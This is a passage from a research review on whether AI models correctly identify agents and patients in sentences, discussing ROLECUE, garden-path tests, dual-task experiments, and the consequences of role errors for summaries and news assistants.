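Extra training seemed to help here too. After the researchers added 300 examples of each change, plus 300 with the particles deleted, the best model kept only 69% of its answers when the particles were swapped, close to the human figure. But the researchers had labeled the added swapped-particle examples at random, so the model could learn from them that a swap matters but not how it changes the meaning.

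### ROLECUE: asking recent models who acted

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested more recent models and asked them directly who acted. The eight models are open-weight vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each of the 192 generated images shows a man in a red shirt and a man in a blue shirt, with one pushing, feeding, carrying or otherwise acting on the other. All the events are reversible, so a model can't use plausibility to tell who acted.

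The sentences are in German, Turkish, Japanese, Korean, Bangla and English, and each has an agent-first and a patient-first version. The English patient-first sentences are passives. The other languages mostly mark the roles with endings, particles or articles. One Bangla sentence translates word for word as "the blue-shirted man the red-shirted man pushes", and the ending "-ke" on the first "man" marks him as the one being pushed.

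Each model answered three kinds of question:

- **Image only:** who is performing the action in the picture?
- **Text only:** who is performing the action according to the sentence?
- **Joint:** does the sentence correctly describe who is acting in the picture?

The answers were always A or B. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the letters the second time, so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for knowledge.

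The text-only results bear most directly on whether models can find an agent from grammar.

| Model | German | Turkish | Japanese | Korean | Bangla | English passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.5 | 100 | 70.8 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
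| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 45.8 | 16.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 54.5 | 100 | 95.5 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.5 | 36.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 54.5 | 77.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 12.5 | 11.4 |

*Percentage of patient-first sentences for which each model named the right agent, from Abtahi and Maksud. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.*

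Two models made no errors, so recent open models can identify roles from case, even when the patient comes first and the event gives no clue to who did what. The other six have gaps that an average over languages would hide. Apart from MiniCPM, these six did well in Korean and mostly well in Japanese, which both put a separate particle after each noun, but worse in German. The visibility of the marking may contribute to this difference, but the languages also use different constructions, and Abtahi and Maksud warn against ranking languages by these scores.

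Qwen3-VL-8B made no errors in Turkish, Japanese or Korean but got only 4 of 24 English passives right. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. The same model did much better on English passives in the joint test, so its errors seem to depend on the question as well as the construction.

### What a score below chance reveals

A model that can't interpret a sentence should score about 50%, so a score far below that needs an explanation. A model that always treated the first noun as the agent would score zero on sentences that put the patient first.

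Qwen2.5-VL-32B is the clearest case. Its text-only score in German, 8 out of 22, is weak evidence because it could easily be bad luck. The score covers only 22 sentences because the researchers left out those about chasing for models that struggled to tell the chaser from the chased in a still image. In the joint test, the model was right on only 18.8% of 352 judgements about German patient-first sentences. Half of the descriptions were true, so guessing or always saying yes would score about 50%. To score 18.8%, a model has to connect the sentence with the picture and get the connection backwards.

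Suppose the model takes the first noun as the agent with probability h. If it reads the remaining sentences correctly, its accuracy is 1 − h, so h is about 0.81. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is (1 − h)/2, so h is about 0.62. On this simple account, the model used the first-noun heuristic for between three-fifths and four-fifths of the sentences. The 352 judgements reuse the same 22 sentences, so the estimate is rougher than it would be with 352 different sentences.

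Qwen3-VL-32B, from the next generation of the same family, is nearly perfect on the joint test in every language and order. The two models are about the same size, so size alone can't explain the earlier model's weakness in German.

MiniCPM's scores were even lower, but the researchers had to score it differently from the other models. In the joint test, it got 6.8%, 6.0% and 10.8% on patient-first sentences in German, Turkish and Bangla, although it did well on many agent-first sentences. For the other models, the researchers averaged the probabilities of A and B over the two versions of a question. MiniCPM's interface doesn't provide comparable figures, so they counted an item as right only if both of its answers were right. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25% and always answering "A" scores zero.

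MiniCPM may therefore have reversed the roles, or it may have chosen the same letter by default when it couldn't interpret the sentence. A fixed preference for one letter would also have produced low agent-first scores, so the patient-first order clearly made the task harder. But the low patient-first scores don't establish that MiniCPM took the first noun as the agent. Counting the contradictory pairs in the raw answers, which the researchers have released, would show which explanation is right.

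### Right about each part, wrong about the match

Some models identified the agent in the picture and the agent in the sentence, but misjudged whether the two matched. When Abtahi and Maksud compared a model's two separate answers themselves, the result was up to 44.9 percentage points more accurate than the model's own judgment of whether the agents matched.

Much of it comes from a bias towards yes. Let a be the share of true descriptions that a model accepts and b the share of false ones. Because half of the descriptions are true,

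accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

share of yes answers = (a + b) / 2

The paper gives the accuracy and the share of yes answers for the largest gaps, and one can calculate a and b from these.

| Model and sentences | Image only | Text only | Joint | True ones accepted | False ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, Japanese, patient first | 99.4 | 100 | 54.5 | 99 | 90 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, Turkish, agent first | 99.4 | 100 | 56.2 | 97 | 85 |
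| Qwen3-VL-8B, Japanese, agent first | 99.0 | 100 | 63.3 | 97 | 71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Turkish, patient first | 99.0 | 100 | 65.1 | 89 | 58 |

*Four of the largest gaps between separate and joint answers, in percent.*

These models accepted nearly all the true descriptions and most of the false ones. In an exploratory analysis of the first row, the researchers raised the confidence threshold for a yes, setting it for each action using the other actions. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 87.8%. InternVL3.5-8B evidently detected most of the mismatches but was still biased towards answering yes.

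Six of the ten largest gaps involve agent-first sentences, where the first-noun heuristic gives the right answer, so these gaps can't come mainly from that heuristic. They more closely resemble the WOGLI results, in which models accepted any sentence with the right words in it. LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted almost everything in several languages, so Abtahi and Maksud report those results separately. A yes-or-no question about a match can therefore make a model seem unable to assign roles when it can, a bias that asking "Who did it?" avoids.

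### Do warnings help?

The researchers tried two longer prompts on cases where models had failed, but neither helped reliably. In one, they warned the model that the word order might be unusual and told it to use case marking. In the other, they told it to identify the agent in the image, then the agent in the sentence, and compare them.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Plain question | Warning about word order | "Identify both agents first" |
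|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, agent first | 62.5% | 55.2% | 54.2% |
| Turkish, patient first | 62.5% | 65.1% | 50.5% |

*Joint accuracy with different instructions.*

The warning was unlikely to help with the Japanese sentences, because their word order was normal. More importantly, the models still had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write down the two agents before comparing them. The experiment shows that telling these models to take care, or to think in steps, doesn't work as well as asking the two questions separately. It doesn't show whether reasoning at length before answering would help, and the researchers didn't try giving worked examples.

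### How well the researchers checked the material

For half of ROLECUE's images, three recorded assessments agreed on who was acting. For the other half, the two stored assessments are identical and have the same annotator ID, so one person may have made both. Two reviewers checked the sentences in each language, but the records don't show how the researchers recruited them or whether they worked independently. The review form also displayed the intended roles next to each sentence, so reviewers could confirm that the sentence could have that meaning, but not that a speaker would arrive at it unaided.

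The two large models scored perfectly, which suggests the sentences have no serious fault, since badly marked roles should have caused them errors too. There is still no comparison with native speakers. The German lettuce experiment showed that people don't always follow case either, although the events in ROLECUE are much less odd than a lettuce watering a gardener. Each language has only 24 patient-first sentences. The instructions were always in English, which could affect some languages more than others.

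### Why most tests of case don't ask who acted

Larger test sets exist for many languages with case, but nearly all consist of minimal pairs, in which two sentences are almost identical but only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For example, *TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025) includes a Turkish pair meaning "I trust my wife's taste a lot". The verb for "trust" requires the dative ending on "taste", and the incorrect version has the accusative. Several models chose the right ending in 97% to 99% of such pairs. *TurBLiMP* also presents some pairs in all six orders of subject, object and verb, and even the best models lost some accuracy when the order changed. This is evidence that the models' grasp of case depends partly on familiar word order. But in the "trust" example, the speaker does the trusting in both versions,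 so a model can pass without working out who does what.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 languages but tests only whether verbs agree with their subjects. *RuBLiMP* (2024) has 45 sets of 1,000 Russian pairs, each contrasting a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. *TatBLiMP* (2026) introduces a similar set for Tatar and lists a Japanese one, JBLiMP, whose pairs come from linguistics journals. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) includes Hindi sentences in which the subject has the ergative marker "ne", and tests whether a model then predicts the matching verb form. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026), models had most trouble with the ergative, which is rarer in Georgian text than the other cases. *Does Incomplete Syntax Influence Korean Language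 Model?* (2024) changed the word order or dropped case markers, and reports that a Korean model handled this flexibly. That result doesn't show whether the model uses a case marker correctly when it contradicts word order.

None of these sets tests role conflict directly, and minimal pairs of this kind can't. "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt" and "Der Kunde warnt den Arzt" are both grammatical German, so grammar alone should not make either more probable. Testing whether a model can tell them apart requires asking it who did the warning.

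### Leading closed models

There is little direct evidence about the strongest commercial models. Reinig and Markert tried ChatGPT on 102 WOGLI pairs in February 2023, but its answers varied with small changes in wording and between attempts, so they reported no score. Abtahi and Maksud ran three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for reference and described their scores as generally high, with some variation between languages and uneven coverage.

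*Lost in Compression* (Lukauskas, 2026) is mainly about software that shortens prompts by deleting words that seem unimportant, but it includes a small test of GPT-5.4-mini on Lithuanian, another language with case endings. Each of the 75 items had a Lithuanian passage containing one object-first sentence, and the model had to say who performed the action. It was right every time with the full passage. After the software cut the passages to about a third of their length, accuracy fell to 82.7%, compared with 98.7% for English versions with ordinary word order.

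As Lukauskas acknowledges, GPT-5.4-mini could have earned its perfect score without using case, because the question named the patient and the model could find the agent by elimination. When the model made errors on the shortened passages, it answered that the passage didn't specify who had acted, and never named the patient as the agent. That answer would be correct if the software had deleted the ending that marked the agent. Lukauskas hasn't yet checked which endings survived, and plans a version of the test with a neutral question and each participant appearing in both roles.

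## Comprehension tests in English: passives, odd events and misleading sentences

In some English tests, grammar and the heuristics give different answers because the sentences use passives, relative clauses or events that make no sense. Some researchers measure the probability a model assigns to a verb after two participants have swapped roles. Others ask the model questions about sentences that people often misread.

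### Predicting the verb after a role swap

Many people would continue "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" with "served", but few would if "customer" and "waitress" were swapped. *What BERT is not* (2019) tests BERT on 88 sentences like these and reports how people complete them. The probability that a person supplies a word such as "served" is on average 0.233 higher in the suitable context than in the reversed one, so people who have time to think evidently notice who is doing what to whom.

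These pairs are useful because both versions name the patient before the agent. A model that uses structure should assign "served" a higher probability in the original sentence. A model that only registers which words are present should assign it the same probability in both, and one that takes the first of the two nouns as the agent should assign it a higher probability in the reversed version, where the waitress comes first.

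In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) tested seven models from the GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa families. They subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible version from its surprisal in the implausible one. In *(Un)likely words in context*, they also compared role swaps with two other changes.

| Change | Plausible | Implausible | Early brain response in people |
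|---|---|---|---|
| Participants swapped | which customer the waitress had served | which waitress the customer had served | no difference |
| Verb form changed | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring | no difference |
| One participant replaced | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | differs |

*The three comparisons, with the human results from earlier experiments.*

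The brain response in the table is the N400, which peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually larger when the word is unexpected. It reacts to a replaced participant but not to swapped roles. The models didn't show this pattern. All except the smallest GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to the implausible version in all three comparisons, and the difference was largest when the verb form changed. Lee and colleagues conclude that learning which words often occur together doesn't by itself produce the human pattern.

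The sentences with swapped participants are the most relevant to role assignment, and on those the models did better than the early human response, the N400. Neither the first-noun heuristic nor a guess from the words alone predicts this result. Doing better than the N400 is a modest achievement, though, because it captures only a moment in the reading of a sentence. Lee (2025), in *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing*, traces people's apparent insensitivity to swapped roles to a late step, in which they have to fit a new word into the context without having had a strong expectation. On that account, people do represent who did what, even when their first reaction to the verb doesn't reflect it.

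The comparison of verb forms is weaker evidence about roles, because "devoured" and "devouring" are different words and a model can respond to the ending alone. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to tell plausible from implausible sentences using the model's vector for the verb. Accuracy was above chance for every model and generally rose most in the middle and late layers. For the changed verb forms, it was already at its maximum in the early layers, where a model has done little to combine the words, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise "-ing".

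In a third experiment, they looked for the attention head that gave the most weight to the subject when the model reached the verb. In the swapped sentences, this head in the smallest GPT-2 put 0.53 of its attention on the subject and 0.18 to 0.19 on the object. In RoBERTa-large, the figures were about 0.7 and 0.05. Plausibility made almost no difference in either model. So even the smallest GPT-2 has a component that separates the two nouns, although its verb predictions did not follow the general pattern. But the subject in these sentences is also the noun nearest to the verb ("the waitress had served"), so a head that attended only to the nearest noun would get the same scores.

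Models can also be sensitive to roles, but too weakly. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) reports that GPT-2 tends to underestimate how surprising role reversals are, given how differently people complete the two versions. Some networks fail altogether. In *Ensemble Kalman filter for uncertainty in human language comprehension*, Bhandari, Lopopolo and colleagues (2025) describe a small network built to study comprehension. Given "Every morning at breakfast the eggs would eat", it treated the eggs as the food with high confidence. Its training data had probably never included eggs as eaters. The network followed the plausibility heuristic alone, unlike the models that Lee and colleagues tested.

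Their models date from 2018 and 2019. In a more recent test, *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), every model gave the plausible sentence in every pair a higher probability than the minimally different implausible one. This is weaker evidence about roles, because changing one word can make a sentence implausible without swapping anyone's role. It does show that these models reliably distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which they could do instead of using grammar when answering questions.

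### Seven structures that people get wrong

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) is the largest comparison of people and models on direct questions. It covers 31 models and seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four are garden-path sentences, which suggest a wrong first reading that a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to think the man hunted the deer until they reach "ran".

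OpenAI doesn't let users switch off its models' reasoning, so the researchers ran GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort. They also wrote a plain version of every sentence, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted".

| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, plain version, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. *Did the chef hire someone?* | 41.7 | 65 | 94 | 98 |
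| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. *Did the man hunt the deer?* | 13.3 | 32 | 87 | 27 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. *Did the policeman see the lights?* | 29.7 | 45 | 92 | 53 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. *Are there complex houses?* | 18.5 | 45 | 81 | 80 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. *Who did the student like?* | 32.3 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
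| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. *Did the barber climb the mountain?* | 36.9 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. *Can you ignore head injuries?* | 28.0 | 83 | 82 | 94 |

*Percentage of answers scored as correct, with one example of each structure. The first four rows are garden-path sentences. The high-effort column adds the gains that Amouyal and colleagues report to the low-effort scores.*

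GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden-path sentences with low effort and about 88% with high effort. On the other three structures it scored 93.7% with low effort, so it had little room to improve.

People scored poorly, but they worked under much harder conditions than the models. They saw one word at a time, each for 400 milliseconds, and couldn't go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong, which helps explain how people could score below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. People who read under the same conditions in an earlier study answered easy questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" correctly 95% of the time, so time pressure isn't the whole explanation. But "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" is harder to work out from memory than on the page, and the gap between 98% and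 32% mostly reflects the advantage of being able to look back. Amouyal and colleagues similarly suggest that models do well on these sentences because they have more working memory, and worse on garden paths because those require a reader to discard an interpretation.

### Which of these questions test roles?

Only three of the seven structures test whether a model can tell participants apart when identifying who did something or to whom it happened, and in two of those three a model can answer correctly using a shortcut.

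The question about the sentence with the student, the teacher and the man already says that the student liked someone. A model could find whom from the ordinary phrase "the teacher that the student liked" alone, without working out who called whom or who sat. A harder question would be "Who called the man?"

The question about the banker sentence concerns the main verb, whose agent is the first noun. A model that always took the first noun as the agent would conclude that the banker climbed the mountain and correctly answer that the barber didn't, so GPT-5's perfect score is no evidence against the first-noun heuristic. The score does rule out a general tendency to say yes, because the right answer is "no".

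The sentences about the chef test this most directly. "Hired" first looks like an active verb with the chef as its agent, but "worked" shows that someone hired the chef. A reader who relies on the first-noun heuristic, or who keeps the first reading, gets the wrong answer. The plain version, "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime", means the same thing and is followed by the same question, so the difference between the two scores comes from the structure.

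| Model | Plain version | Garden path | Garden path with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 76 | – |
| Gemma-27B, instruction-tuned | 95 | 31 | – |
| Llama-90B, instruction-tuned | 93 | 36 | – |
| Qwen-32B | 86 | 53 | 78 |
| Qwen-14B | 79 | 34 | 69 |

*Percentage of correct answers to questions like "Did the chef hire someone?", from Amouyal and colleagues.*

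Gemma-27B dropped from 95% to 31%, well below chance, so it seems to have taken the first noun as the agent in most of these sentences. Llama-90B and Qwen-14B did much the same. This is the clearest sign in these English tests that models can mistake a patient for an agent when the usual signal, here "which was", is missing.

It isn't clear whether word order or plausibility misled the models, because the two cues often agree in these items. Examples include a doctor tested last week, a headhunter recruited last week, and a policeman arrested during a raid. Doctors test people, headhunters recruit them and policemen make arrests, so a reader who ignored word order and chose the likelier doer would make the same mistake as one who relied on word order. The cues disagree in a few items, such as "The robots manufactured last quarter malfunctioned". Reporting the two kinds of item separately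 would show which heuristic is responsible.

### What longer reasoning changes

More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on the chef sentences by 29 points, Qwen-14B's by 35 and Qwen-32B's by 25. These models could evidently work out the right roles but failed to do so when they answered quickly, which fits the "good-enough" account of human reading.

The benefit of reasoning depends on the model. Reasoning lowered Qwen-0.6B's score on the chef sentences by 34 points and the smallest DeepSeek model's by 28, but barely affected o3 and o3-mini. On the banker sentences, Qwen-0.6B lost 46 points while Qwen-1.7B gained 38. Reasoning seems about as likely to worsen small models' answers as to improve them. The individual figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers ran each model only once with full reasoning, but used eight prompts without it.

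An earlier study by the same team, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), found that prompting models to reason step by step made no significant difference. It tested older models and used only sentences like the one about the man and the deer. The scoring of those sentences has a separate problem.

### Did the man hunt the deer?

The expected answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "no". But the sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, and a deer running into the woods during a hunt may well be the animal he is hunting. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily", but they follow earlier experiments in scoring "yes" as wrong.

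The plain version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", doesn't lead readers to parse "the deer" as the object of "hunted". Yet GPT-5 scored 27% on it, five points lower than on the garden path version. People scored 19% on the plain version and 13% on the garden path. Most errors on these items therefore come from readers drawing a sensible conclusion that the scoring counts as wrong, rather than from being misled by grammar.

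The same doubt applies to GPT-5's 55-point gain from extra reasoning. The model may have corrected its reading of the sentence, or it may have decided that a yes-or-no question about an unstated fact should be answered "no". Its gain on the chef sentences is better evidence of improved role assignment, since low-effort GPT-5 got 98% on the plain version. The policeman question has a milder form of the problem, because someone who saw that the lights were off arguably did see the lights, and GPT-5 scored only 53% on the plain version.

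Some verbs avoid the difficulty. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" means that the boy washed himself, so the right answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is "no". In the earlier study, grammar mattered most for such sentences, and people did significantly better on the plain version than on the garden-path version. Verbs like "hunt" leave the question open, and with a plausible object the difference fell just short of significance. Plausibility mattered most for these verbs, and replacing the deer with a child, an implausible thing to hunt, strongly affected people's answers.

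The researchers also tested the models without yes-or-no questions, by having them split each sentence in two. A correct answer would be "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A program then checked whether the deer appeared in the same sentence as the hunting. Nearly all the models got more than 90% right on plain versions of every type, and all did worse on garden paths. This is better evidence than the yes-or-no answers that the word order misleads models, because a model can split the sentence correctly without stating what the man was hunting. The image generator DALL-E 3 made the same mistake and drew the boy washing the dog.

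Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, makes an even closer comparison, between the same sentence with and without a comma after "hunted". The words, their order and the doubtful scoring stay the same, so any difference must come from the comma. Models answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" much more often without the comma.

Ding also tested 24 open models, with up to 70 billion weights, on new fragments that followed a garden-path sentence. The models became more likely to treat "the baby" in a fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby" as the object of "washed". Averaged over 22 models, the garden-path sentence roughly doubled the odds of the object reading on the discovery items, raising the log-odds by 0.72. That was about three-quarters of the rise after a sentence in which the noun really was an object.

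A left-to-right model computes its vectors for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and does not update them afterwards. To test whether these vectors caused the effect, Ding replaced them with vectors from the version with the comma, in which the deer is already a subject. This removed almost two-thirds of the effect on average across the nine models tested, and nearly all of it in the two largest. Replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" left the effect intact.

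This goes further than most probing work because it shows that the model uses its record of a noun's grammatical role when processing later text. But it doesn't explain the wrong answers about the deer. Sentences that left a stronger trace didn't lead to more wrong answers, so the trace and the errors probably have partly different causes.

In all of these sentences, the man hunts and the boy washes on either reading. The mistake is to add a victim for the man to hunt or a dog for the boy to wash. A summary with this mistake would contain an invented patient, not a straightforward reversal of two people's roles.

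### Reading while doing arithmetic

Ferreira's experiments with people, by contrast, used sentences in which the two nouns can swap places. According to Bhandari and colleagues, she found that about a quarter of students took "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog did the biting. People seem to make more of these mistakes while doing another task. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) looked for the same effect in models.

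They used sentences describing plausible events, such as a bartender blending a cocktail, and implausible ones, such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Each came with two further clauses about other people, followed by a question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Every model read the sentences in three ways:

- **Alone**, with nothing added.
- **With sums to ignore.** The researchers placed a piece of arithmetic after each word, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and told the model to disregard it.
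- **With sums to solve.** The input had the same form, but the model had to do the arithmetic before it answered the question.

The sums ranged from two one-digit numbers to three numbers of 30 digits each. If a model simply found everything harder while calculating, its accuracy should fall on all sentences. If it relied more on plausibility, accuracy should fall mainly on the implausible ones. Emura and Sugawara measured this with a difference in differences:

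gap = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

shift = gap while solving sums − gap in another condition

They also ran a small version of the experiment with people, whose results make a convenient example.

| | Alone | Sums to ignore | Sums to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |
| Gap, from unrounded figures | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

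*Human accuracy, from Emura and Sugawara.*

The shift is 3.9 points compared with reading alone (6.4 − 2.5) and 2.9 points compared with ignoring the sums (6.4 − 3.5). The second comparison is more informative because the sentences look the same in both conditions and only the task differs.

The human figures are weak evidence. The researchers recruited 33 people but analysed only 14, after dropping those who did too badly on the sentences or the sums, and they ran no statistical tests. Each person had 65 trials spread evenly over six conditions, so each percentage in the table is based on about 150 answers at most. By a rough calculation, the shift of 2.9 points has a standard error of about 6 points.

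### Which models shifted

As predicted, GPT-4o was less accurate on implausible sentences when it had to solve the sums than in either of the other conditions, in four of the six constructions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, also showed statistically significant drops in four constructions, but their accuracy stayed close to 100% throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did worse whenever there were sums in the sentence, whether or not they had to solve them. For these four, the interruption seems to have lowered accuracy, rather than the extra work.

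The accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences can widen without a change of strategy. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of plausible sentences and 99% of implausible ones right, which are odds of 999 to 1 and 99 to 1. If calculating cuts both odds to a tenth, accuracy falls to 99.0% and 90.8%. The gap grows from 0.9 points to 8.2, although plausibility still affects the odds by the same factor. When scores are near 100%, the advantage of plausible sentences barely shows until the task gets harder. This is a particular concern for o3-mini and o4-mini.

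Other details of GPT-4o's errors do suggest that it relies on plausibility. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also became more likely to say "no" when the right answer was "yes" and the event was absurd. Models often lean towards "yes", which could explain why they agree that the bartender blended the cocktail, but it can't explain why they wrongly say "no".

Emura and Sugawara also looked at which sentences the three models got wrong only while calculating. All three had the most trouble with sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift" and "The uncle bought the nephew for the toy". GPT-4o also often failed on passives. Without the small grammatical words, the remaining words in all these sentences are in a sensible order, such as "chef, send, friend, gift" or, for a passive, "bartender, blend, cocktail". The researchers conclude that under load the models rely on the order of the main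 words and their knowledge of the world.

For GPT-4o's passives, that means using both heuristics at once, since the bartender is both the first noun and the likelier doer. If GPT-4o had relied on plausibility alone, it should have made just as many errors on sentences like "The cocktail blended the bartender", where the first noun is the doer, but it had less trouble with those. Ferreira's participants showed a similar pattern.

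The chef and uncle sentences fit the noisy-channel account better, since deleting "to" or "for" is enough to make them sensible. Misreading them also doesn't change who the agent is. A model that misreads "The chef sent the friend to the gift" still treats the chef as the sender and only confuses what was sent with who received it. GPT-4o's errors on passives bear more directly than any others in this experiment on whether models track who acted.

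### What the exclusions leave out

Before the analysis, Emura and Sugawara removed every construction on which a model scored below 80% when it read the sentences alone, because they wanted to see how calculating affects the reading of sentences that a model normally understands. Their results therefore don't show how often models misread implausible sentences in general. Ferreira's students, who got about 75% of implausible passives right, would have fallen below the same threshold.

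This exclusion removed two of the eight constructions for all seven models. Both were like "gave the candle the daughter", which people also often misread. It removed three more for Gemma-3 and one more for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers had also chosen only models that got at least 70% of implausible sentences right. The results therefore largely leave out the sentences on which models are most likely to follow plausibility over grammar, even without distraction.

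The idea that arithmetic uses up a model's resources is a loose analogy with people. A person adding numbers may forget the beginning of the sentence, while a model still has all of it in its context. The comparison with ignored sums shows that the instruction to calculate affects GPT-4o, but this could be because the model has to write its answer after a long stretch of figures. Emura and Sugawara acknowledge that other prompts or kinds of interruption might give different results.

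### Newer models

Published English tests of this kind do not seem to cover models released in 2026. GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest closed model in any of them, and the study with arithmetic used older ones. The closest exception is the image-based ROLECUE test, which includes English passives and on which versions of GPT-5.6 did well overall. Given how much GPT-5 gained from longer reasoning, newer models may well get nearly all of these isolated sentences right with enough time to reason. The most trouble here came from patients that look like agents, in sentences without an obvious passive, when models answered quickly in the middle of another task, so that combination would be worth testing on newer models.

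## What the findings mean for summaries of events and intentions

The tests so far mostly covered one action in one sentence. To summarise a complaint, a meeting or a news story, a model must assign roles within each sentence, keep track of each participant from one sentence to the next and, if the summary explains why people acted, infer what they intended. Single-sentence tests directly measure only role assignment, but a mistake there carries over into the other two tasks.

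### How a misread passive moves a motive

A personnel file might say, "Mr Lee was reported by Ms Okafor. She had been warned by him twice." Lee warned Okafor twice before she reported him, so an investigator might suspect that she was retaliating.

A reader who takes the first participant in each sentence as the agent will instead conclude that Lee complained and Okafor gave the warnings. The suspicion of retaliation then shifts to Lee.

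| What the reader gets wrong | Resulting story | Likely suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lee warned Okafor twice, then she reported him | Okafor retaliated |
| Roles in both sentences | Okafor warned Lee twice, then he reported her | Lee retaliated |
| Roles in the first sentence only | Lee warned Okafor twice, then he reported her | No retaliation: Lee acted on his warnings |
| Roles in the second sentence only | Okafor warned Lee twice, then she reported him | No retaliation: Okafor acted on her warnings |
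| Order of events only | Okafor reported Lee, then he warned her twice | Lee retaliated |

*Five readings of the same two sentences.*

Every role error in the table changes the suspicion, so an investigator needs the right roles to judge the motive. The investigator also needs the order of events. "Had been" puts the warnings before the report, and a reader who misses this suspects the wrong person even with every role right.

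All five stories make sense, so someone who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt it. The reader also can't tell from a wrong summary which step failed. The titles "Mr" and "Ms" make the pronouns clear here, but if both people were women, the second sentence would read "She had been warned by her twice". A model that took "she" to mean Lee would then produce the same story as one that resolved the pronouns correctly but reversed the roles.

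Even a reader who gets the roles and the order right can only suspect a motive. "Warned" could mean a formal reprimand, a threat or friendly advice. If Lee threatened Okafor, she had a good reason to report him, but if she reported him for stealing, the warnings may be unrelated. A careful summary would state the events and leave the motive open unless the file contains evidence of it.

Small error rates add up over a long document. Suppose a model assigns roles correctly in 99% of reversible clauses, where either participant could plausibly be the agent. If its errors are independent, the probability that it gets 20 such clauses right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Errors with a shared cause may be harder to notice. A model that misreads one passive in the complaint may well misread the other, and the two errors together produce a coherent story.

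### What audits of news assistants count

The best-known errors of deployed systems involve news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and journalists reviewed 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources (31%), and a significant inaccuracy in 20%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with a quote.

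None of these figures is a rate of role errors, because the reviewers didn't count reversed participants separately. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts failures into 38 types, including quotes credited to the wrong speaker, opinions credited to the wrong holder, false causes and incorrect relations between entities. It has no type for a reversed agent and patient.

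Some of the examples involve the wrong participant. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, although the article it cited named the right speaker. Gemini said that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, but the new British law banned selling and supplying them, so the error moves the offence from the seller to the buyer. Gemini may have confused the two roles or just paraphrased "ban" carelessly, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

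Other examples have the right participants but misrepresent why they acted. Gemini described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as applying to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House had presented them as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT stated that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder, but the police had begun the new investigation while his appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer considered the error unfair to the police, presumably because it made them look slower to act. As with Lee and Okafor, a mistake about timing can change how people's conduct looks even when every role is right.

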